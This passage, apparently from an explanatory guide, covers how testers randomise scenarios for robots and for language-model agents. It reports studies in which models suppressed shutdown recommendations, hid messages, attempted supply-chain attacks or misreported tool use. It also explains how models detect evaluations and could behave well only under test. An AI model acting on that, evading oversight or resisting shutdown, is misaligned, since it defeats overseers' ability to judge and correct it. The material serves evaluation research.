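A warehouse robot that drives through an amber light has missed the warning or failed to respond to it. An agent built on a language model can also break an explicit instruction, for instance by hiding a message from its manager. Testers can randomise the details surrounding that choice, as they do the look of a warehouse, and check whether the agent breaks the rule more often in some versions. However, a language model may work out that the manager is fictional and act differently as a result.

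### Eleven workplaces and twelve factors

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a large experiment of this kind. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where they had the opportunity to misbehave, over a total of 628,653 runs. In one workplace, the model drafts an employee's emails and can fail to send one that opposes an urgent purchase of computer chips. In another, it sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends shutting the model down. In others, it works as a spam filter, a security analyst or a reviewer of transcripts from copies of itself.

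The team calls such acts unsanctioned behaviour, meaning the model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or people's intentions. They avoid "misaligned" because a model might do these things for other reasons, such as confusion. For each workplace, they wrote a specific description of the act, and a second language model checked the transcripts against it.

They varied 12 factors:

| Factor | Group | What varied |
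|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the instructions give the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether the company's aims clash with the model's goal |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will apparently review its actions |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether misbehaving would have the intended effect |
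| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning |
| Conduct instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the instructions warn against misaligned acts |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the instructions urge it to act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How the instructions tell it to think |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
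| Date | Non-strategic | One of eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The label that marks its written reasoning |

The strategic factors come from a theory called instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. A factor counts as strategic if the theory implies that it affects whether misbehaving would serve the model's goals. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division between strategic and other factors as a judgement call.

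Some "non-strategic" factors are substantive, such as an instruction to consult people, which is a good reason to act differently. Others, such as the date and the reasoning tag, should not affect whether the model hides a message. The software drew each factor independently for each run, so that one factor's effect would not be mistaken for another's. A few factors made no sense in some workplaces, so the team left those combinations out.

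### The regression

The team estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

The odds of an unsanctioned act are exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)), where b sets the base rate for one model in one workplace and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that the current value of factor i adds to the exponent. Each factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, so the odds are 1 to 19. If a goal conflict doubles the odds, they become 2 to 19, or 9.5 per cent of runs. If an instruction to act independently then triples them, they become 6 to 19, or 24 per cent.

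Odds ratios suit this study because the base rates differ so much, although they can mislead, as discussed earlier. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds.

The formula has no terms for combinations of factors, so a factor that matters only when another is present will show up as a smaller, averaged effect. When the team pools several models, the formula also uses a single effect per factor for all of them, so opposite effects in different models can cancel.

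### Strategic and non-strategic factors mattered about equally

To compare the two groups, the team fitted the regression with neither group, with each group alone and with both. Let A be the gain in predictive accuracy (measured by log-likelihood) from the strategic factors alone, B the gain from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the gain from both together. The share due to strategic factors is then

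(A − B + C) / 2C

This averages what the strategic factors contribute when they are added first (A) and last (C − B). The share was slightly over half overall, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. It didn't clearly rise or fall with the models' capability.

In that result, the largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflicts, warnings against misaligned acts and instructions about independence, which all give a model some reason to change what it does. The reasoning tag had very little effect. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the misbehaviour came from irrelevant details.

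More filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models less, while Google's barely changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results, so a pooled average would hide these effects. The changes are not clear evidence of a failure of invariance, because in some workplaces extra filler meant six false security alerts to review instead of two, and a model might overlook the real incident simply because it had more work.

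Järviniemi and colleagues also analysed each model in each workplace separately. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases, which suggests a tendency that holds across scenarios. Whether the act would succeed made little difference. The team takes this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but notes that its hints about success were often subtle, while a threat or a conflict might take up several paragraphs.

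Some of the recorded acts look harmless on inspection. More capable models tended to react more to goal conflicts, and the Claude 4.5 models reacted most, especially in the chip-purchase workplace. In those transcripts, the team found that the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the urgent email. A serious disagreement within the company is arguably a good reason to ask. GPT-5's overall rate of 9 per cent is even less informative, because all 678 of its recorded acts came from one workplace, where it summarised a security review. The team warns that confusion may explain some of the acts recorded there.

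### Tuning a scenario until it misbehaves

The models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of the workplaces, so the team had to edit the scenarios until some models did. This risks circular analysis, which means choosing a scenario because it shows an effect and then using it to explain that effect.

Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which the company plans to replace the model, and keeps editing it until the model misbehaves. If the tester then removes the threat of replacement and the model misbehaves less, that is only weak evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself. The tester kept the edits that produced misbehaviour with the threat in place, so almost any later change would probably have lowered the rate.

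Luck is one reason, as with the difficult scenes that a search picks out, and a fresh set of runs would correct for it. Fresh runs would not correct for the second reason, which is that the edits may have a real effect, but only in combination with that particular threat, date and wording. A placebo change, such as a different date, helps to check for this. If it lowers the rate as much as removing the threat does, the threat has no special effect.

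Järviniemi and colleagues judged each edit by its effect across random draws of the factors, rather than by its effect in the one combination most likely to cause trouble, and they tried the edits on randomly chosen models. An edit that passes these checks shouldn't favour runs with a threat over runs without one. The researchers also registered their research questions in advance.

These precautions protect comparisons between versions of a scenario, but they don't make the scenarios typical. The team chose workplaces where misbehaviour occurred, so the rates it found can't be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave in an ordinary office. In its summary of the study, UK AISI makes the same point about earlier research and adds that an AI might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

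Most of the acts the study recorded were mild, but its newest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so a tester can't assume that newer models will misbehave as mildly. Another reason for caution is that some models in the study wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

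### What evaluation awareness is

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to act on that belief. Researchers measure it in three ways, which can give different results: asking the model directly, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined. The probes scored above 0.7, meaning that, given one random prompt of each kind, they ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the models encode a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it to decide what to do.

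An agent's behaviour can also depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a prompt was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its limits. A single figure for awareness would not show this difference.

Models' awareness that they are being tested already interferes with real assessments. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, the testing organisation Apollo Research could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because awareness made the results too hard to interpret. Filtering the training data may not solve this. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, describes removing every example that mentioned a test from an early stage of training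 and then seeing awareness rise again later.

### What randomisation can and cannot hide

Randomisation can weaken a cue that reveals a test. In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of a model's conversations are tests, every test uses the same fictional company, and the company's name appears in one real conversation in 10,000. When the name appears, the chance that the conversation is a test is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or 99 per cent. If the tester instead draws the name evenly from 1,000 names that are equally rare in real conversations, each appears in 0.1 per cent of tests, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent. It falls to the base rate of 1 per cent only if each name is as common in tests as in real use.

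Several weak clues can also combine into strong evidence of a test. Suppose three independent details are each ten times as common in tests as in real conversations. Seeing all three raises the probability of a test from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. When a test varies names, dates and layouts, the varied details therefore have to occur about as often, and in the same combinations, as they do in real use.

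*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, as models grow, they rely less on a prompt's format and more on its content to recognise tests. If so, shuffling the format will help less with the largest models. Shuffling also cannot remove a difference present in every test, such as the absence of real stakes.

### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

The blog post *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* builds on the argument that even a test with realistic names and screens differs from deployment in how much harm the model can do. Testers who don't yet trust a model have to limit the harm it can do during a test, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do harm. A model disposed to misbehave only when it mattered could behave well in tests and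 badly afterwards. It wouldn't need to recognise every test if it could confidently identify a few real opportunities to misbehave.

The argument assumes that the model has an aim its developers would reject, pursues it consistently across situations, and can tell when its actions have real effects. The post acknowledges the assumption of consistency and mentions an alternative, in which a language model plays different characters and might take on a bad one in deployment without having planned to wait until then. Tests could miss that problem too, though for a different reason.

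The argument also assumes that tests are safe, which is not always true. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported on UK AISI tests in which models had internet access and their cyber-misuse filters were off. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Some tests have therefore had real stakes by mistake. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described security changes it had since made to its testing. Better containment is necessary, but it may make tests easier to distinguish from ordinary use.

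The post proposes measuring the problem by having a team of human experts, assisted by language models, work in a mock test and in a mock deployment with real tools and real risks, and try to tell which was which. If they couldn't, a model of roughly expert ability probably couldn't either. This inference holds only if the team is at least as good as the model at telling the two apart, and the mock versions differ in the same ways as the real ones. The post presents no results from such an exercise and says the method is unlikely to work for models far beyond human ability.

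The post suggests that tests need not cover every kind of deployment as long as the model can't know which kinds they cover, which would be the case if the testers chose the kinds at random. To check this, the post recommends training a classifier to recognise some kinds of test and then measuring how well it recognises kinds it hasn't seen, much as a robot tester uses a held-out factor. A reader objects in a comment that among a billion real uses, some will look more like deployment than any of a much smaller number of tests.

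### Two agents that pass the same test

In February 2026, a mathematical result set out what a finite test can establish about an agent that may recognise it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses "alignment hypothesis" for a full account of how an agent behaves in every possible situation, and makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of interaction histories.
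2. The possible agents include some that act on a signal z, which is correlated with whether they are in a test.
3. Two of these agents behave identically in every tested history, whatever value of z a test can produce, but differently somewhere else.

No test of this kind can tell the two agents apart, even if it is repeated many times. The probability of any test record depends on the tester's moves, the signal and the agent's responses. These are the same for both agents, so both are equally likely to produce any given record.

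The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which already states that two such agents exist. The theorem doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce the bad one. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and accepts that tests can still find failures and support claims about the conditions they cover. He also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implicit. This shows that such an agent can exist, but it doesn't show that developers create them by accident.

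A toy example connects the theorem to randomisation. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the lava, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes a risky shortcut to save steps whenever there are few guardrails. All three can pass the test. Removing the guardrails from half of the test layouts would expose the second and third agents, but the tester would have to think of varying the guardrails.

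Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings. I is the mutual information between the setting and what the agent observes, which is zero if the observations reveal nothing about the setting. If I is 0.01 (using natural logarithms), the formula allows a difference of up to 14 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of less than one point, I must be below 0.00005. Making a test more realistic lowers the maximum difference, but what remains could still matter for rare and severe acts.

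### Tests built from past conversations

One way to make tests realistic is to take them from real use. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for doing this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, after automatically removing identifying details.

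They measured the evaluation awareness of GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone oversees it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The traditional tests were recognisable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Format therefore still mattered for a capable model, at least when the cue was this obvious.

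The comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. Before a release, the new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and the change of style could help it recognise the test.

The method also produced useful forecasts. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Both figures cover only the types for which OpenAI had such prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but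 the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. The team had another language model make up the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent means it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulating model didn't have these resources, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

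Simulated deployment answers the objection about artificial prompts better than the one about stakes. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do serious harm, and a simulation can include such a chance only if one occurred in the conversations it draws on. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Past conversations also can't show what a model would do with powers that earlier models lacked. The tester gives up control over the factors as well, so simulated deployment complements a randomised test but can't replace it.

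### Real coding sessions

A second response comes from UK AISI, which compared a simulation with its own staff's work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The team built on Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and software that another model interacts with. To make the simulation more realistic, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a coding agent that UK AISI staff used.

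They then separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. They summarised the tasks in real Claude Code sessions and ran the same tasks in the simulation, so the environment was the main remaining difference. Shown one real and one simulated transcript, most of the models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Even if no judge could do better than 62 per cent, the probability of some behaviour could still differ by up to 24 percentage points (2 × 62 − 100) between real and simulated transcripts.

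In the tasks designed to test for sabotage, the model acted as a research assistant at an AI company and could quietly do poor work on safety research. All of the models tested could distinguish these transcripts from real coding sessions more easily than they could the transcripts of other tasks. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable, because if the same unusual tasks also arise in deployment, they will raise the same suspicion there and the test will still be representative. That is a fair reply about the task itself, but it assumes that such tasks are about as common in real work as in the test, and it doesn't address whether the consequences are real.

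The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. Without written reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases, compared with 26.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. With written reasoning, the figures were 17.1 and 36.3 per cent. The team accepts that it could have missed a model that sabotages research only when very confident of not being caught.

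In Petri, the model running the test can rewind a conversation and try again, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or mentions a test. The last version of each conversation is therefore partly selected for showing no suspicion, which complicates these figures. For this reason, the team measured results separately for the last version, for any version and for the average over all versions.

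### When the variation itself looks odd

Random changes can also make a test less convincing. Drawing every factor separately may produce combinations that no real workplace would contain. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues used dates from July 2024 onwards for every model, so a model released in late 2025 might detect that its supposed job began before its release.

The evidence that variation raises suspicion is limited. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how their 12 factors affected the odds that the Claude 4.5 models would mention a test. Extra filler had a modest effect on two of the three models, and the reasoning tag sometimes did too, but with no clear pattern. Even a goal conflict or a threat at most doubled the odds, which surprised the team. In the OpenAI study, the detector also classed about one real conversation in 20 as a test, often because a user was informally trying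 out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If odd variants raise suspicion, they can distort a robustness result. In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 10 per cent of plain runs and 60 per cent of oddly varied ones. It therefore breaks the rule in 9 per cent of plain runs and 4 per cent of varied ones. The agent appears to behave better under variation only because it suspects a test more often.

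A tester can reduce this problem by linking the draws, so that the date fits the software version and the company fits the type of work. Anthropic added a realism classifier to Petri and rewrote its less plausible scenarios, and both changes lowered evaluation awareness in a trial with ten models. *StealthEval* uses a probe to score how test-like each prompt is, then has a language model rewrite the prompt in a more natural style. Rewritten prompts need the same human review as any other edited variant.

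It is better to keep all the runs, including those in which the agent mentions a test, and report how often the agent broke the rule and how often it appeared to recognise the test in each version of the scenario. Discarding the runs that mention a test leaves a sample that isn't random, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, one researcher's study of 32,000 runs with six models, found that the framing of a prompt was a more reliable signal of changes in refusals than remarks about tests in the model's reasoning.

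## Judging what a passed test shows

If a warehouse robot completes 300 simulated runs under random floors, shelves and lighting without a failure, then by the rule of three its failure rate under those variations is probably below 1 per cent. Its owner will usually want to conclude more, such as that the robot will cope with a floor nobody has simulated or can work safely in a real warehouse. The table lists five claims that a pass might support, from weak to strong.

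| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely fails under the sampled variations | Enough independent runs, and a checker that catches failures |
| It rarely fails under new values of the same factors | Runs with values kept out of training, such as new floor textures |
| It rarely fails under new kinds of variation | Runs with whole factors kept out of training, such as dust on the lens |
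| It behaves reliably in the real setting | Real runs, or simulated runs whose errors the tester has measured against real ones |
| It pursues the intended goal | Tests in which the goal and each plausible shortcut lead to different behaviour |

The order is only a rough guide, because a robot can work well in one real building and still fail under kinds of variation that never occur there.

### When the test resembles the training

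An agent that passes a test using the same randomiser as its training has handled a familiar kind of variation. For *VLK* (June 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk to objects and carry boxes, using images rendered from 3D scans of a laboratory and an apartment. They reported how often four versions of the policy walked successfully in the simulated laboratory when both the lighting and the camera varied.

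| Variation in training | Success in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Training on one kind of variation prepared the policy for more of the same kind, and most of the gain came from the lighting. The result doesn't show how the robot would handle a change that was missing from both training and test, such as a smeared lens. In training, the camera moved by at most 2 cm and turned by at most 3 degrees, which covers small mounting errors but not a new viewpoint.

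The VLK team concludes that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot. That may well be true, but the team ran this comparison only in simulation. In separate trials, the physical robot walked to the named object in 39 of 40 attempts. These took place in the two rooms that had supplied the scans, with the furniture rearranged, so they are good evidence about those rooms but only weakly support claims about others.

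Testing an agent within the range of conditions it was trained on is a sensible first check, because agents can still fail there. Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole against backgrounds whose colours came from half of the full colour range. Its scores varied widely between colours within that half.

### Held-out values and held-out factors

To support a claim about how an agent handles new values of a factor, the tester keeps some values out of training. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) does this for a low-cost robot arm. Of its 22 simulated backgrounds, 18 appear in training and four only in testing. Of its 138 objects, 48 appear in training, 43 are new objects of familiar kinds (such as a different bowl), and 47 are of new kinds. Reporting results separately for each group shows how far the agent's ability extends beyond the training objects.

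For a numerical factor, the tester should also say whether the new values lie inside the training range. In VLK, the main light's brightness setting ranged from 400 to 1,500 in training. A test at 1,000 might use a value that was never drawn in training, but the policy would have been trained on settings above and below it. A test at 2,500 would be much stronger evidence of robustness to bright light.

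A held-out factor is a whole kind of variation that appears only in the test. It is usually harder to handle than variation seen in training. In LIBERO-Plus, the retrained model improved far less on starting poses, which it had not been trained on, than on camera changes.

An agent that passes on a few held-out factors may still fail on many others. If it passes on three, the formula used earlier for ten textures gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent, on the share of factors that would make it fail. The bound assumes that the tester drew the three at random from all the factors that matter, but testers can only hold out factors they have thought of.

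Robustness to visual changes is also weak evidence that a policy can handle new tasks. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (October 2026) tested twelve policies for humanoid robots on simulated household tasks. One policy, DM0.5, completed 78 per cent of familiar tasks by default and 63 per cent under the strongest visual changes. It completed only 17 per cent of new tasks in familiar scenes.

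The ranking also depended on how strong the changes were. Another policy, XR-1, scored 81 per cent against DM0.5's 75 per cent under the mildest changes, but 55 per cent against 63 per cent under the strongest. If a tester reported only that XR-1 was "the most robust", that finding would reflect the range of changes chosen for the test as much as the policy.

### How a public benchmark loses force

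A factor is no longer held out once developers add it to the training. If an agent fails when the camera moves, its developers might train it on camera changes and run the test again. A higher second score may reflect a real improvement, but it no longer shows how the agent handles an unfamiliar kind of change.

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the version with the best score. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and runs each for 200 independent episodes. The standard error of each score is 2.8 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The team would publish a score of about 85 per cent for an agent that is no better than the other 19. If the team tested that agent again on new episodes, its expected score would be 80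 per cent.

Hickok collects signs that the original LIBERO benchmark has become a much weaker test. A policy with only 0.54 million parameters scored 95.1 per cent on it. In another experiment, a policy given a code for each task instead of a written instruction nearly matched the best published results, so a robot can score highly without understanding language.

One remedy is to keep part of the test private, as Hickok does with 37 of the 47 objects of new kinds. The private objects gradually become less useful if developers can submit as many versions as they like and see each score. Another remedy is to generate new scenes. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses many procedurally generated scenes for each task to make overfitting difficult. Generated scenes protect against memorised layouts, but they can all share the same unrealistic physics.

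### From simulated variation to a real robot

The largest real-world comparison of randomised factors covered here is Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, with more than 10,000 physical trials. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models in LIBERO-Plus, entirely in simulation on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Each version saw different factors vary in training. They then tested the versions under unfamiliar simulated conditions and on a physical robot. Averaging the published success rates over the five tasks gives these results:

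| Variation in training | Simulated test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Stray objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five factors | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that this spatial variation strengthens the link between the policy's visual input and its movements. A simpler explanation is that a real camera or table is never exactly where the simulator puts it, so a policy trained on a range of positions can tolerate the error. The team's list of variations for the real test includes neither camera position nor table height, which fits both explanations.

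In VLK, by contrast, lighting mattered far more than the camera. The two studies used different robots, tasks and ranges, and VLK's comparison included no real-world test, so their rankings of factors may not hold for another agent.

The seven versions ranked in the same order in the simulated and real tests, but the gap between simulated and real scores differed between tasks. With all five factors varied in training, the policy stacked bowls in 65 per cent of simulated runs and 63.1 per cent of real ones. It hit a block with a hammer in 49 per cent of simulated runs but only 11.5 per cent of real ones. Subtracting the average gap of 15 points from every simulated score would therefore have given badly wrong estimates of the real scores for both tasks.

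Training in a simulator can also raise the simulated score much more than the real one. A version trained with reinforcement learning and randomisation placed a cup correctly in 87 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 44 per cent for the version trained on demonstrations with all five factors. On the real robot, the figures were 51.4 and 41.0 per cent. *Contact-Anchored Policies* warns more generally that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance.

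### Three matched tasks

The LocoManiLab team built simulated versions of three real tasks and tested three policies in both settings, with 20 simulated and 10 physical trials for each policy on each task. The table gives the simulated success rate followed by the real one.

| Policy | Open a fridge | Carry a cup | Move boxes from a conveyor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 100% / 80% | 85% / 70% | 45% / 60% | 76.7% / 70.0% |
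| GR00T N1.7 | 55% / 50% | 80% / 60% | 25% / 50% | 53.3% / 53.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 45% / 40% | 85% / 50% | 20% / 50% | 50.0% / 46.7% |

The average ranking was the same in simulation and the physical trials, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. Three policies can be ranked in only six orders, so chance would produce a match one time in six. GR00T N1.7 and Fast-WAM differed by two successes in 30 physical trials, and their order on the cup task was reversed. GR00T's averages were identical because two errors cancelled out: the simulation overestimated its success on the cup task and underestimated it on the conveyor task.

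The team trained each policy separately for the two settings, using simulated demonstrations for one and real ones for the other. The comparison therefore shows which type of policy tends to learn these tasks better, but not whether a particular trained network will behave in reality as it did in simulation, which someone about to deploy that network needs to know.

### Good rankings and wrong failure rates

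Hickok ran the same five trained policies in simulation and on a physical arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times, but the simulation overestimated their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation also ranked three policies correctly but underestimated their success in most cases, by 7 to 14 points. As with learned world models, the error can go in either direction.

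Studies often use a correlation to summarise how well simulated and real results agree. *H2RBench* (2026) explains the two usual kinds. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Neither measures whether the rates are equal. If three agents succeed 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time in simulation but 20, 30 and 40 per cent in reality, both correlations are 1 even though every simulated rate is 30 percentage points too high.

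Published correlations between simulated and real results are often high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, with less certain results for opening and closing things. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across three tasks, and *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.74 for success rates. But in *X2Real*, a policy that put glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts never succeeded in simulation. It reliably put a spoon in a bowl in both settings, but with different movements.

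These figures are specific to particular simulators and tasks. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the correlation between simulated and real results for threading a rope was 0.24 in a standard simulator and 0.71 in the team's own simulator, even before the team matched its colours to the real scene. Some simulators have been checked very little. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results on a single task with three policies.

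Most of these studies also compare different policies or tasks, but a robustness tester needs to know whether the simulator correctly predicts which changes will make one particular agent fail. *WorldComposer* comes closer to testing this than most, because its comparison covers several levels of unfamiliarity for each policy.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a tester can afford a few dozen real runs, they can use them to correct a much larger simulated test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester draws scenes at random from the conditions of interest, runs a random sample of n scenes both in reality and in simulation, and runs N further scenes only in simulation. With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one,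 the basic estimate of real performance is

(average of f over the N scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

The second term estimates the simulator's bias and removes it. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 88 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 60 scenes tested both ways, it succeeds 51 times in simulation (85 per cent) and 45 times in reality (75 per cent). The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 78 per cent.

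The correction has its own uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N, so extra simulated runs shrink only the second term. Suppose simulation and reality disagree in 10 of the 60 pairs, with eight successes only in simulation and two only in reality. With a thousand simulated runs, the standard error is then 5.2 percentage points, only slightly below the 5.6 from the 60 real runs alone.

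Simulated results help more when they agree with real results scene by scene. If the real score Y and the simulated score f have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, then Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of Y. Even unlimited simulation therefore improves on using the real scores alone only if ρ is above 0.5.

In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, the method saved real trials only when results within pairs were correlated. They took one policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation averaged 0.72, and the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 per cent. When the π0 test used only the easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

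*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar correction for fine manipulation. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and real runs in intervals that remain valid no matter when the tester stops. This is useful because real trials are expensive and testers like to check results as they come in. With an ordinary interval, stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false claim more likely.

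None of these methods can establish a very low real failure rate from a few real runs. Even if an agent succeeds in a million simulated runs and in all 60 paired runs, it could still fail in reality up to about 5 per cent of the time (3/60) in scenes where the simulation shows success. More simulated runs can't lower that figure.

### Goal or shortcut

Even a long record of success in the real setting doesn't show which rule the agent follows, because a shortcut may keep working until conditions change. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on two explanations after a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

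In an invented example, a robot has learned to fetch a box from a shelf. It may be looking for the box, which is the intended goal, or going to the place where the box always stood in training. The tester considers these two explanations equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1.

| Result | Probability if it seeks the box | Probability if it goes to the usual place | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
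| Passes with a new shelf texture | 95% | 93% | 1.02 |
| Passes with the box moved | 90% | 5% | 18 |

Passing with a new texture raises the probability that the robot has the intended goal from 50 to 50.5 per cent, while passing with the box moved raises it to 94.7 per cent (odds of 18 to 1). If the robot fails with the box moved, the odds become 9.5 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, because the chance of failing is 95 per cent under the shortcut and 10 per cent under the intended goal.

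Repeating the texture test is a slow way to gain the same evidence. It would take about 136 passes in a row to reach odds of 18 to 1, and a robot that passes 95 per cent of the time would almost never manage that. Each failure is slight evidence for the shortcut, because a robot using the shortcut fails 7 per cent of the time and one pursuing the intended goal fails 5 per cent. Allowing for failures, the tester would need about 850 independent runs on average to match one pass with the box moved.

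The result depends on the starting odds. If the box never moved in training, the tester might consider the shortcut nine times as likely as the intended goal. A pass with the box moved would then give odds of 18 to 9 in favour of the intended goal, a probability of 67 per cent. The tester should try more positions, chosen so that a lucky route to one box wouldn't also lead to the next.

The 5 per cent figure also needs support. In CoinRun, the random script reached the coin about 55 per cent of the time. If an agent following the shortcut reached the moved box that often, a pass would favour the intended goal by only 1.6 to 1.

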